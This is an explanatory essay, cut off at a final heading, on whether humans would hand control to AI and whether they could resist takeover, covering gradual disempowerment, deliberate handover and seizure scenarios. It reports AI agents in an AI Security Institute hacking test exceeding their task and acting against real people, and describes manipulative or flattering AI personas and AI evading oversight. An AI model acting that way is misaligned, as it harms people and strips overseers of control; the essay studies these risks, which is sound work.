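# Would humans cede control to AI systems, and could they resist an AI takeover?

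## What ceding control means, and the ways power could pass to AI systems

Ceding control to artificial intelligence (AI) means handing decisions to AI systems, deliberately or gradually, until people can no longer take them back in practice. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will or without its knowledge. Writers have worried about both since the age of steam. In late 2026 the subject became a public dispute over "handoverism", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) as planning to let AIs take charge. Whether people would hand over control, and whether they could stop or reverse the handover, depends a good deal on what "power" and "control" mean.

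### Power, control and delegation

Power is the ability to get a wide range of the outcomes one wants, through money, force, office, information or command of technology. The philosopher Adam Bales uses the word in much the same way in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), where money counts as power because it helps almost anyone with almost any goal. Control is narrower and applies to particular decisions. People control what a system does if they can notice what it decides, decide otherwise, and have their own decision take effect. Someone can therefore have control with little power, like a clerk who can freeze a payment run, or great power with little control, like a president who may have no idea what the tax office's software did last night.

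Delegation means letting another party decide while keeping the practical ability to take the decision back. A company's owners, for example, let a manager do the hiring but can sack the manager. People cede control when they lose that ability. To keep control of a decision they have passed to a machine, they must be able to notice a bad decision, decide against it, and enforce the change. They need all three abilities because each depends on the others. Somebody who cannot tell that a decision is bad, for instance, has no reason to overrule it. People must also be able to use these abilities in practice. A legal right to switch a system off gives people little control if nobody could bear the consequences of using it.

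Alignment is different from control. An aligned AI system reliably pursues what the people it serves want or value, and they might be very happy with it even if no human had any control over it. People could also keep a badly misaligned system under firm control by regularly correcting it. Much of the debate over ceding control is about whether alignment could ever be good enough to make control unnecessary.

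### A bank passes its lending to AI

A bank that lends to small businesses is an invented but plausible example. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists financial services among the high-stakes settings where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may be used.

At first the AI only gives advice. A loan officer reads the file and the system's recommendation, then decides. If the system keeps recommending loans to restaurants that are bound to fail, officers who know the trade will notice this in the files and turn the applications down, so the bank easily passes the test.

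Then management lets the system decide and has an officer sign off. On paper little has changed, since every loan still needs a signature. But suppose each officer now signs three hundred decisions a day, nearly all of them sound. Nobody can read that many files, so the first thing officers lose is the ability to notice a bad decision. Something similar happened at Starbucks in South Korea in May 2026, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). The company launched a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. A generative AI tool had reportedly produced the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval, some reportedly signed without opening the attachments, and none of them raised the history. The slogan itself was reportedly added later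 and never sent for approval, so sign-off failed twice. The paper calls the slide from real review into rubber-stamping the "Schufa slip", after a German credit-scoring company.

Still, the bank at this point is delegating under poor supervision and has not ceded control, because it employs people who can judge a loan unaided. An auditor could pull two hundred files, have officers judge them without seeing the system's answers, and compare the two. If the results were bad, management could put the officers back to work on every application, though that would mean a slow and expensive year.

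Over the next decade the officers retire and the bank does not replace them. The system now weighs thousands of signals, which no remaining employee could do, and the bank's prices and staffing depend on its speed. The bank loses control around when the last person who could judge a loan without the system leaves. From then on it learns of a bad loan only from a default, perhaps years later, or from the system's own reports. The board can order less lending to restaurants but cannot say which restaurants, so the system has to interpret the order. The board can still turn the system off, but the bank would then have to stop lending, which would mean closing down.

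The machine made every decision in both the second arrangement and the last, so its authority hardly changed, but by the last there was no longer an alternative to it. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, still had an alternative when it needed one. Chin and colleagues report that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and that, by the company's account, it did the work of 700 agents, settling routine queries in under two minutes where people had averaged eleven. Then service got much worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and committed the firm to rehiring. Klarna could rehire because there were still people who knew how to answer a customer. A bank looking for loan officers twenty years after the whole industry had stopped training them would be in a worse position.

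Chin and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to ask whether "humans" are in control without asking which humans, and of what. Our bank may have lost control of its lending while the country has not lost control of credit, because a regulator could close the bank and its customers could go to a rival that still employs officers. That fallback is weaker if the rivals have all taken the same step, and weaker still if they all bought the system from the same supplier. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for connecting large language models to businesses' own software.

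### Three kinds of disempowerment

Much would have to happen to get from a bank that cannot lend without its software to a humanity that has lost its say in the world, and Bales's paper helps explain what. It begins with a plausible but flawed argument that people will lose power because AI systems will gain it, and one party's gain in power is another's loss.

Bales distinguishes two meanings of "power". Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise wouldn't. That person need not be a victim; a basketball coach has power over a team that has agreed to the training. Power to do things is the capacity for a broad range of actions, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients benefit too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that almost any goal is easier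 to reach with more resources, which is a reason to seek power to do things. Concluding that people would be disempowered takes further premises, which Bales identifies for three forms of disempowerment.

*Domination* is illegitimate power over people. On one view, an AI system dominates people if it merely has such power, even if it never uses it, but Bales concentrates on cases where it does. An AI system would have a reason to use that power only if human labour were useful to it or human interference threatened it. A weak system could not dominate anyone, and an extremely strong one might not benefit from human labour or be threatened by human interference. The system's capability therefore has to fall between these extremes, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, which may or may not exist. Force also has to work better than trade. It often doesn't between nations, and people under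 attack would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled.

*Incapacitation* means that people lose the capacity to build decent lives, with food, shelter, friends, and something worth doing. An AI could cause this without giving anyone orders, by using up the land and energy. Whether it would do so depends mostly on its goals. A system whose goal is to advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs few resources. A system whose goal is to make money, with no limit on amount, time, or method, has what Bales calls a broadly-scoped goal, and could always use more resources. Bales thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such goals.

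*Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, whether voters or a single dictator would otherwise have made them. It can occur without the other two. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of Earth and live well there, but AI systems run the rest of the galaxy and humans have no say in it. Our bank is a small example. It bullies nobody, and its customers may well get better loans than before, but people no longer decide where the credit goes.

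Bales says that arguments for more radical disempowerment need stronger premises, and calls the existing arguments for the strongest premises speculative. Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. The paper dates from April 2024, and its premises about capability now seem less speculative than its premises about goals. Bales's list also includes the claim that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems. If that is right, even a hostile takeover would probably begin with a lot of ordinary delegation.

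### Control without controlling the AI

Most writing on "loss of control" means losing control *of the AI*. Chin and colleagues call this work essential but also ask what people need in order to keep getting the things they care about. They define control as the ability to choose realistic goals that would not come about by themselves, and then to reach them dependably. By this definition, people do not control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, or a win in an honest lottery, because they cannot dependably bring it about. Control requires that people can set goals and change them. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which is close to the three-part test above, and enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Finally, the parts of their organisation have to work towards roughly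 the same ends.

Defined like this, control of AI is different from control of what people care about. People can lose control of what they care about without any AI gaining it. For example, courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence cannot do their job, although no AI is running them. More hopefully, people might keep control of what they care about without controlling AI. A comparison not found in the paper is farming, where people cannot control the weather but usually get a harvest because they have stores, irrigation and other fields. If human institutions keep enough spare capacity and skill, then perhaps the food supply, hospitals and elections can go on working among AI systems that nobody commands. Chin and colleagues therefore care less about preventing every failure than about keeping failures recoverable, as they are when someone misses a train or a government loses an election.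 They advise organisations to give AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and to reduce a system's responsibility once it does a job worse than the people it replaced.

Unlike the weather, a sufficiently capable and hostile AI might study the irrigation system and look for a way around it. Chin and colleagues accept that if AI could completely undermine human oversight, no amount of control over human systems would preserve our ability to achieve our goals. Their argument therefore covers a wide range of AI systems, including all those that are merely unreliable or disruptive, but not the powerful ones that prompt fears of takeover. It also offers little reassurance about a benevolent AI ruler, because control includes setting the goals. If an AI fulfilled people's every wish but they could no longer change the direction of their society, they would have lost control of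 it in this sense too.

### Four routes

Most people could lose power in four ways. In gradual loss, often called gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state step by step, and human influence dwindles although nobody seizes power. In a deliberate handover, people transfer governing authority to AI systems that they believe will serve human interests. Ruxandra Teslo writes in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that many in San Francisco consider this one of the better outcomes. In a seizure by AI systems, the systems take decisive power by force or deceit. In a seizure by people using AI, a government, company or faction uses obedient AI systems to take power from everyone else.

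The bank lost control gradually, and when that happens, people tend to lose the ability to notice first. In a handover, people would knowingly give up enforcement. Seizure by people is different because at least one person would still pass the test, while everyone else would fail it.

### Early statements

Most of these ideas are older than the machines they describe. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in which Samuel Butler, under the name "Cellarius", warned that machines were gaining ground on people day by day. Butler expected the machines to treat us kindly, as we treat horses and dogs, and proposed, jokingly it seems, that people immediately destroy every one of them. If that was impossible, Butler added, our servitude had already begun. This is the enforcement part of the test. Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery,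 A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, expected machines to take control at some stage, and cited *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had reused the letter. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained how this could happen even with a working off switch. People rely on feedback to control a machine, and if it runs faster than they can follow, they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. A bottle factory set to maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learned that it should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that people had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...", which is roughly the alignment problem.

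The best-known statement of the gradual route comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) quoted a long passage of his in *Why the future doesn't need us*, taking it from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski expected machines to gain power without a voluntary handover or a seizure. People would let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions worked better, until running society became too complex for human minds, and by then "turning them off would amount to suicide". The bank's board is in the same position with its off switch. If people did keep control of the machines, Kaczynski thought a tiny elite would hold it. Joy considered the bombings criminally insane but reluctantly saw some merit in the reasoning.

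### What AI systems can do in December 2026

Kaczynski was guessing about machines that did not exist. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin contrasts 2024, when people were dealing with chatbots, with 2026, when they are using AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to AISI, today's agents browse the internet, write and run code, and collaborate with other agents, and developers use them to speed up AI research. They often work autonomously on open-ended tasks, and sometimes they do more than anyone asked. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of the institute's own hacking tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, and that several other organisations had similar incidents. The institute paused its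 riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access and began to monitor runs in real time. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October.

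## The view that control will be lost gradually through competition and convenience

AISI could pause its riskiest tests because it is a government institute with no customers to lose. A company that paused its agents would probably lose business to one that kept them running. On the gradual view, ordinary pressures like this are enough to make humanity lose control, even if every AI system does roughly what its owner asks.

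The fullest case comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They use "aligned" of institutions as well as machines, so an economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They make six claims, in this order:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
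2. People keep these systems aligned partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
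5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If they all drift, especially together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The second claim matters most. A government that lets its farmers starve will soon run out of food, so it has a reason to keep them alive whatever its constitution says. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection is hard to appreciate because no society has ever been without it. Many states have been cruel, but all of them needed people, which limited how cruel they could be and for how long.

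This argument has fewer premises than a takeover story because, as Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the AI systems need not be misaligned, disobey, revolt or collude. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the loss must be permanent to count as an existential danger, so a whole civilisation would have to end up in the same position as the bank. A gradual loss could still be fast. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who estimated in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty.

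### Why firms stop checking

Two earlier writers had described much of this. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning would make society better at getting whatever it can measure, and that patterns of behaviour that happen to expand their own influence could come to dominate. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people could not then go back, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would by then be an AI system and would not want the changes undone.

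In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch describes a scenario in which software that can do a manager's job spreads through every industry, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms trade mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that can run without outside inputs. The staff leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm to consumers, and board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. Eventually the web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

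Critch then retells the story twice, and it ends the same way each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the other, banks automate, whereas in the original story companies bypassed them. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it reaches the same result no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone who wanders off will usually catch up with the rest. If Critch is right, fixing one company or AI system would do little good, because another would take its place.

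Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, similarly argues that technology has historically given societies new options, and military and economic competition has pushed them to take those options. Japan's rulers were able to restrict technology for centuries, until American steam warships arrived in 1853. Within fifteen years the country had begun to modernize. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe for the point that competition constrains the overall outcome, even though everyone may be free to make an uncompetitive choice for a while.

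A game with two firms and invented earnings shows how this pressure works. Each firm has people sign off on its AI's decisions and must decide whether to keep doing so.

| | Rival keeps sign-off | Rival drops sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps sign-off** | Firm 10, rival 10 | Firm 4, rival 14 |
| **Firm drops sign-off** | Firm 14, rival 4 | Firm 7, rival 7 |

If its rival keeps sign-off, a firm can raise its earnings from 10 to 14 by dropping it. If the rival drops sign-off, the firm can raise its earnings from 4 to 7 by doing the same. A firm therefore earns more by dropping sign-off whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop it and earn 7, although each could have earned 10 if both had kept it. They might earn less because neither is now faster than the other and both pay for mistakes that nobody caught. The managers could understand all of this and still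 drop sign-off.

Suppose a regulator fines any firm that drops sign-off. If its rival keeps sign-off, a firm that drops it earns 14 minus the fine, which is less than the 10 it would earn by keeping it only if the fine is above 4. If the rival has dropped sign-off, the firm earns 7 minus the fine by doing the same, which is less than the 4 it would earn by keeping it if the fine is above 3. A fine above 4 that is always imposed therefore makes keeping sign-off the better choice in both cases. A fine of 3.5 would stop a firm from following its rival but not from going first. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the fine must exceed 16 to have the same effect on a firm that cares only about its average earnings. The regulator must also be able to fine both firms, which is a problem if they are in rival countries.

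Firms might also keep sign-off without a regulator. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed friendly critique, Tom Davidson (2025) points out that the leaders of companies and countries would probably face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each firm keeps sign-off until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that drops it first gains 4 once and loses 3 in every later round, which isn't worthwhile if it values each round at more than four-sevenths of the one before. Patient firms that can see what the other is doing could therefore keep sign-off, but a firm that expects to go bankrupt this year, or to win the whole market, has little reason to be patient.

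The game also assumes that the firms regret the result. If they earned 12 each after dropping sign-off, they would be happy with the result and would lobby against the fine, while any harm would fall on their workers or the public. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe looks more like this, and it is harder to fix because the firms have no interest in fixing it.

Mowshowitz doubts that rules requiring human oversight would survive. Overseers who know they can't judge the AI's decisions, and who slow everything down when they try, are likely to be replaced. An AI system barred from owning assets could find a person to hold them on its behalf. Mowshowitz also asks how countries that can't agree to pause AI development would agree to limit AI use, which involves far more people.

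### The economy

When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, consumer spending was about 70 percent of the American economy, and labour's share of income had stayed near 60 percent for over a century. People earned most of their money by working and spent it on what they wanted, so firms mostly made things that people wanted. If AI did the work instead, those wages would no longer go to people, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

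Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody had to know what to calculate. AI systems can increasingly do both. When employers hire people, they also pay taxes and follow safety and minimum-wage rules, and they face few such costs when they use AI. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them will spend years learning it, which makes the machines more necessary. The change may not look like a loss at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues show a simple model in which wages rise for a while before they collapse.

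"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two possible economic outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though entertainment costs next to nothing.

Davidson replies that the money would still go to people, because people own the capital. If AI systems draw no wages, all income goes to the owners. If they do, competition among cheaply copied systems could push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Davidson expects wealth to become very concentrated, but among humans.

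Kulveit answered this in *Also very rough response*, a comment that began a long exchange. Owners may not manage to hold the right assets while the economy is being transformed. Ownership also depends on a state willing to enforce it. A co-author added that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. And people can receive income in name without having any say over it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue for His Majesty, who once had a great deal of say in how to spend it. (Another participant objected that English kings hardly lost power quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded one of them.)

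The co-author also noted that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But such laws restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they mainly favour the humans who are allowed to invest. On the economics alone, Davidson has the stronger argument, because Kulveit and colleagues explain how most people could lose their economic power but not how humans as a whole would lose their wealth.

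That would take a further step, and Mowshowitz supplies one in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Mowshowitz reads Cowen as assuming that people would own, and therefore control, every AI system. He expects many owners to let their systems run themselves because it is more efficient, and some to set them free entirely. An owner who can never interfere, for fear of falling behind, has power over the system much like the board's power over our bank.

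### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as spreading from person to person, a bit like organisms. Some, such as recipes and money, spread because they are useful, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, even the most harmful ones had to leave enough people alive and functioning to pass them on, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with their community. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas by themselves, that limit no longer applies.

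Kulveit and colleagues see Sydney, a moody, manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023, as an early and fairly harmless example of culture that survives partly because machines reproduce it easily. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

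People have reasons to welcome AI into culture. An AI companion is patient at any hour, and people who refuse to use AI may find it harder to take part in culture once everyone else uses it. The resulting culture could even be lively. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to Indigenous cultures in North America today, many of which produce more elaborate art and have stronger ties between tribes than before, yet remain marginal within modern states.

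Davidson doubts that culture would turn against people who still had the money. Davidson expects them to pay for what they like, and others to copy those who are visibly doing well. Kulveit replies that this takes people's tastes as given, when culture largely forms them, and gives the example of anonymous social media accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks, though the people running them from India and Pakistan have almost no money. Davidson answers that humans would still own the AI systems producing the culture. Ownership gives some protection against an ideology that favours human extinction, but not much against clickbait, which people already produce for money.

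### The state, and how losses spread

States have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and even a dictator needs police, who might refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this dependence on people. AI businesses could fund the state much as oil funds a rentier state, automated forces would be less likely to refuse an order, and surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Governments would adopt these systems partly because their rivals had. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them, and what existing ones mean.

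Kulveit and colleagues use their fifth claim to answer the obvious objection that voters would step in. Displaced workers would be numerous and angry, so a party that promised to tax the machines and restore jobs ought to do well. But voters would have to use the state to repair the economy while companies used their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

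Fixing the problem in one area can also move it to another. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, while the government no longer depends on them. If it protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. If the country adopts more direct democracy to restrain the government, whoever shapes public opinion gains power over the law. And if one country holds back from adopting AI altogether, the countries whose people have the least say may end up with the strongest economies.

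Davidson wonders why three systems that start out serving people wouldn't keep each other in check instead. To address the income problem, Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest, so they wouldn't need a new grant every year. The state would still have to respect their ownership, but taking away property is probably harder than cutting a benefit.

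Kulveit and colleagues show that democratic correction could fail, but not that it would. The outcome depends heavily on timing, because voters have the most leverage while the state still needs their taxes and labour, and that may be before most of them feel that anything is wrong.

### Whether AI advisers would sound the alarm

Davidson's strongest objection is that the leaders who stand to lose power would probably resist. If AI systems are aligned, presidents and the heads of AI companies can ask them what will happen, and the systems will truthfully answer that these leaders are about to lose their power. Only a few dozen people would have to agree to stop, and Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would all let themselves be pushed aside.

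A warning would not be enough in the two-firm game, however, because the managers already know that both firms will end up with 7. They need a way to hold each other to an agreement. One of Kulveit's co-authors adds that even people who would all gain from an agreement can fail to settle how to divide the gains. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases. Once some leaders accept, others have to do the same to stay competitive.

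Kulveit also questions whom the advisers would work for. A government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution, and the person nominally in charge might have little power over it. If it served the president personally, the country would be well on its way to dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asks in return why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the system's goals, or why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's stated purpose of protecting its people. Neither question has been answered convincingly.

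After criticizing the argument, Davidson offers a better version of it. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them. Companies may stop selling systems that give embarrassing warnings, and come to believe their own excuses. The few people who still use truthful AI may sound like partisans, so nobody listens to them. Davidson finds this coherent and more convincing than expected, but still guesses that with alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Critch is far more pessimistic. In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gives a personal estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction.

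Davidson adds that people could wait and deal with a gradual problem as it appeared, with AI's help. That works only if they can detect the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control over military systems may go undetected until human authority has gone, and notes that the concept still needs a formal framework. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. But they do not settle where the point of no return lies, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

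### Whether people would put up with it

The most thorough sociological criticism appeared in August 2026 in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?*, which objects that gradual accounts contain only feedback that makes things worse. The people in these accounts watch their society slide into catastrophe and hardly react. Jedlička argues that the accounts leave out the social mechanisms through which people interpret a new technology, organise, and fight over it.

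English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI displaces now are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Hollywood's writers did so in 2023, when they went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička imagines a resistance movement of displaced people opposing "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology. He expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions are very different.

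Jedlička proposes a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops. Predicting disempowerment could then prevent it. Jedlička also describes technology as opening a door, an image taken from a book by Alex Roland on war and technology. In that image, people decide whether to go through the door, whereas Dafoe thinks competition pushes them through.

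The gradual view has at least one causal mechanism, competition, which in the two-firm game produces a result that neither firm wants. But the view lacks an account of the opposing forces and their strength. Kulveit and colleagues give revolt only a few paragraphs, in which AI-equipped police prevent it. This assumes that the police get AI before the public is ready to revolt.

But Jedlička doesn't measure those forces either, and concedes that the framework is not a predictive model. The loom-breakers lost, and Jedlička allows that crushing a revolt can entrench the existing order. Jedlička also allows that events could follow the gradual story for a long time before any revolt. Different institutions don't help much either if the countries that hold back fall behind. Neither side establishes how much resistance there would be or whether it would come early enough.

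### Whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad

Some people accept that humanity may lose relative power but doubt that this would be a disaster. The aristocracy lost influence during industrialisation, but many aristocrats went on living well, and most other people gained. People might likewise prosper through trade and secure property rights in a world run mostly by AI. Any individual is already helpless against the rest of society, yet the law protects her. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, their gains would count too.

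A rough calculation shows how people could grow richer even as their share of wealth falls. Suppose that people own 99 percent of all wealth and AI systems own 1 percent, that nobody spends any of it, and that human wealth grows by 5 percent a year and AI wealth by 10 percent. The AI systems would catch up in about 99 years, when people would be about 125 times richer than at the start. After that, people would keep getting richer while their share shrank towards zero.

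Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, and they accept that it need not make anyone's life worse than it is now. They still count it as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chose. They also discuss an essay by Beren Millidge, which argues that England's landowners began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This suggests that owning capital is not enough to keep power.

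The comparison is least reassuring about what happens after control is lost. The entrepreneurs who displaced the landowners had the same physical needs as them, and many of the entrepreneurs' workers later gained the vote. An aristocrat who lost everything could still get a job. If human labor were no longer needed, people would have only their property and legal rights, and would depend on AI systems to respect both. Those who expect a peaceful decline have not explained why AI systems would continue to respect these rights once people could no longer enforce the law themselves.

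## The view that people should hand control to AI they can trust

Supporters of a deliberate handover say people would build AI systems that want to respect human interests, and would put them in charge only after checking that they do. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes this case. The pseudonymous blogger, who wrote it while visiting the research group Forethought, shares some of the fear of gradual disempowerment but thinks it matters most which AI systems end up with the power. On this view, power may go to profit-maximizing systems with no moral aims if nobody chooses, but a good choice could give it to systems that are wiser and kinder than any human government.

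### Handoverism and successionism

The essayist Scott Alexander defended a similar view in *Against Against Handover*, published in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits Alexander with separating two ideas that critics often conflate. Successionism is the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even if that means overriding human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think that having aligned AI systems in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible, whereas almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

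Successionists do exist. Teslo quotes Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, which proposes that humanity may fulfil its purpose by creating its successors, and has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. *a case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* uses the term "weak successionism" for the milder position of accepting that AI will dominate people without killing them, and gives Geoffrey Hinton's idea of a "maternal" AI as the example.

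A handover to a benevolent superintelligence might look from the outside just like what successionists want, but the two views differ in their reasons. The difference would show if the AI ever concluded that the world would be better without people. A successionist would let it act on that conclusion, while a handoverist would say that the AI had turned out to be misaligned.

Bentham's Bulldog takes a position in between. They expect nearly all future beings with feelings to be digital, and think the interests of so many digital beings could outweigh the harm of taking decisions away from humans. This argument would still apply if the handover left most humans worse off. But they also suggest a bargain in which people keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI systems direct the rest of the cosmos. Bales describes much the same arrangement as a form of disempowerment.

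### Five versions, and when to hand over

Alexander describes five versions of handover: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh places them on a slider that starts with human rule today. The first four names suggest how much each version might leave to people. Turkey's generals, who saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic, let elected governments rule but overthrew several that they thought had betrayed it. A Kemalist AI would presumably let people decide everything except the founding principles. President Claude, named after Anthropic's AI model, sounds like an AI head of government. People could keep the legislature and the courts, and perhaps the right to elect somebody else. In a Parliament of Angels, AI systems would presumably write the laws, and people might at most choose which systems sit in it. In political theory,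 a "night-watchman state" only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI night watchman would leave nearly everything else to people, though it would have to be strong enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival.

If the names mean roughly this, the slider doesn't show how easily people could take back control. Voters who can dismiss President Claude have only delegated power. They might never be able to dismiss a night-watchman AI, even though it does far less. Under a Kemalist AI, people could still notice a decision about the founding principles and disagree with it, but they couldn't overrule it.

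Alexander seems to favour the fifth version. In the passage that Teslo quotes, people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". From then on, people would decide only what the AI left to them, which might still be a lot. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent machines called Minds run a civilisation without scarcity, and humans live well under their care. Parekh reports that Elon Musk calls these novels the best picture of an AI future and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once called the Culture the closest picture of a good one.

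Fewer people say in practical terms what should pass to AI, and when. Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account. Under Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which is also fairly specific, AI systems would do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. On this account, the safest time to start is when AI is only slightly more capable than it must be to automate safety research and strategy, presumably because people can still check weaker systems. Bentham's Bulldog would let AI make some important decisions early but wait for "immense cognitive superiority" before turning over most of them. Both proposals may be right, since Redwood's is about getting through a dangerous period and Bentham's Bulldog's is about governing well afterwards.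 But someone who followed Redwood's would already have handed over a lot by the time the other applied.

### Whether government is a service

The argument for handing control to AI has four premises: government is a service, people should entrust a service to whoever performs it best, an aligned AI would govern better than people do, and people could find out whether an AI was aligned.

Bentham's Bulldog supports the first two by arguing that, on several plausible moral views, only the quality of decisions matters, not who makes them. Few people object to denying children the vote. Nobody would insist on asking people who know nothing about cancer which treatments to develop, yet most voters know little about what they vote on. Voters already hand power to representatives, so handing it to wise AI systems would extend an existing practice.

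Voters delegate to representatives because they can remove them at the next election, and most proposals for handing control to AI would take that ability away. The deference expected of children and patients is also limited. Children get the vote when they grow up, and a cancer patient who defers to a surgeon about how to operate still decides whether to have the operation.

A service also needs someone to say what it is for. A good plumber knows more than the householder about pipes but has no special knowledge of how many bathrooms the householder wants. Much of politics is similarly about which goals to pursue, such as more growth or more leisure, rather than how to achieve them competently. Someone who favors handing over control could answer that an AI that listened to everyone would learn more about what they want than a government can learn from an election every few years. That's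 probably true, but people often work out what they want by arguing about it and living with the result, and they might do less of that if their arguments no longer decided anything.

A cleverer reply, from Bentham's Bulldog, is that if self-rule matters, an AI with better moral judgment than ours would know this and leave people to run their own affairs. The AI might do this, but people would then govern themselves only as long as it allowed them to. On one view Bales discusses, that would already count as domination.

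### Whether AI would govern better

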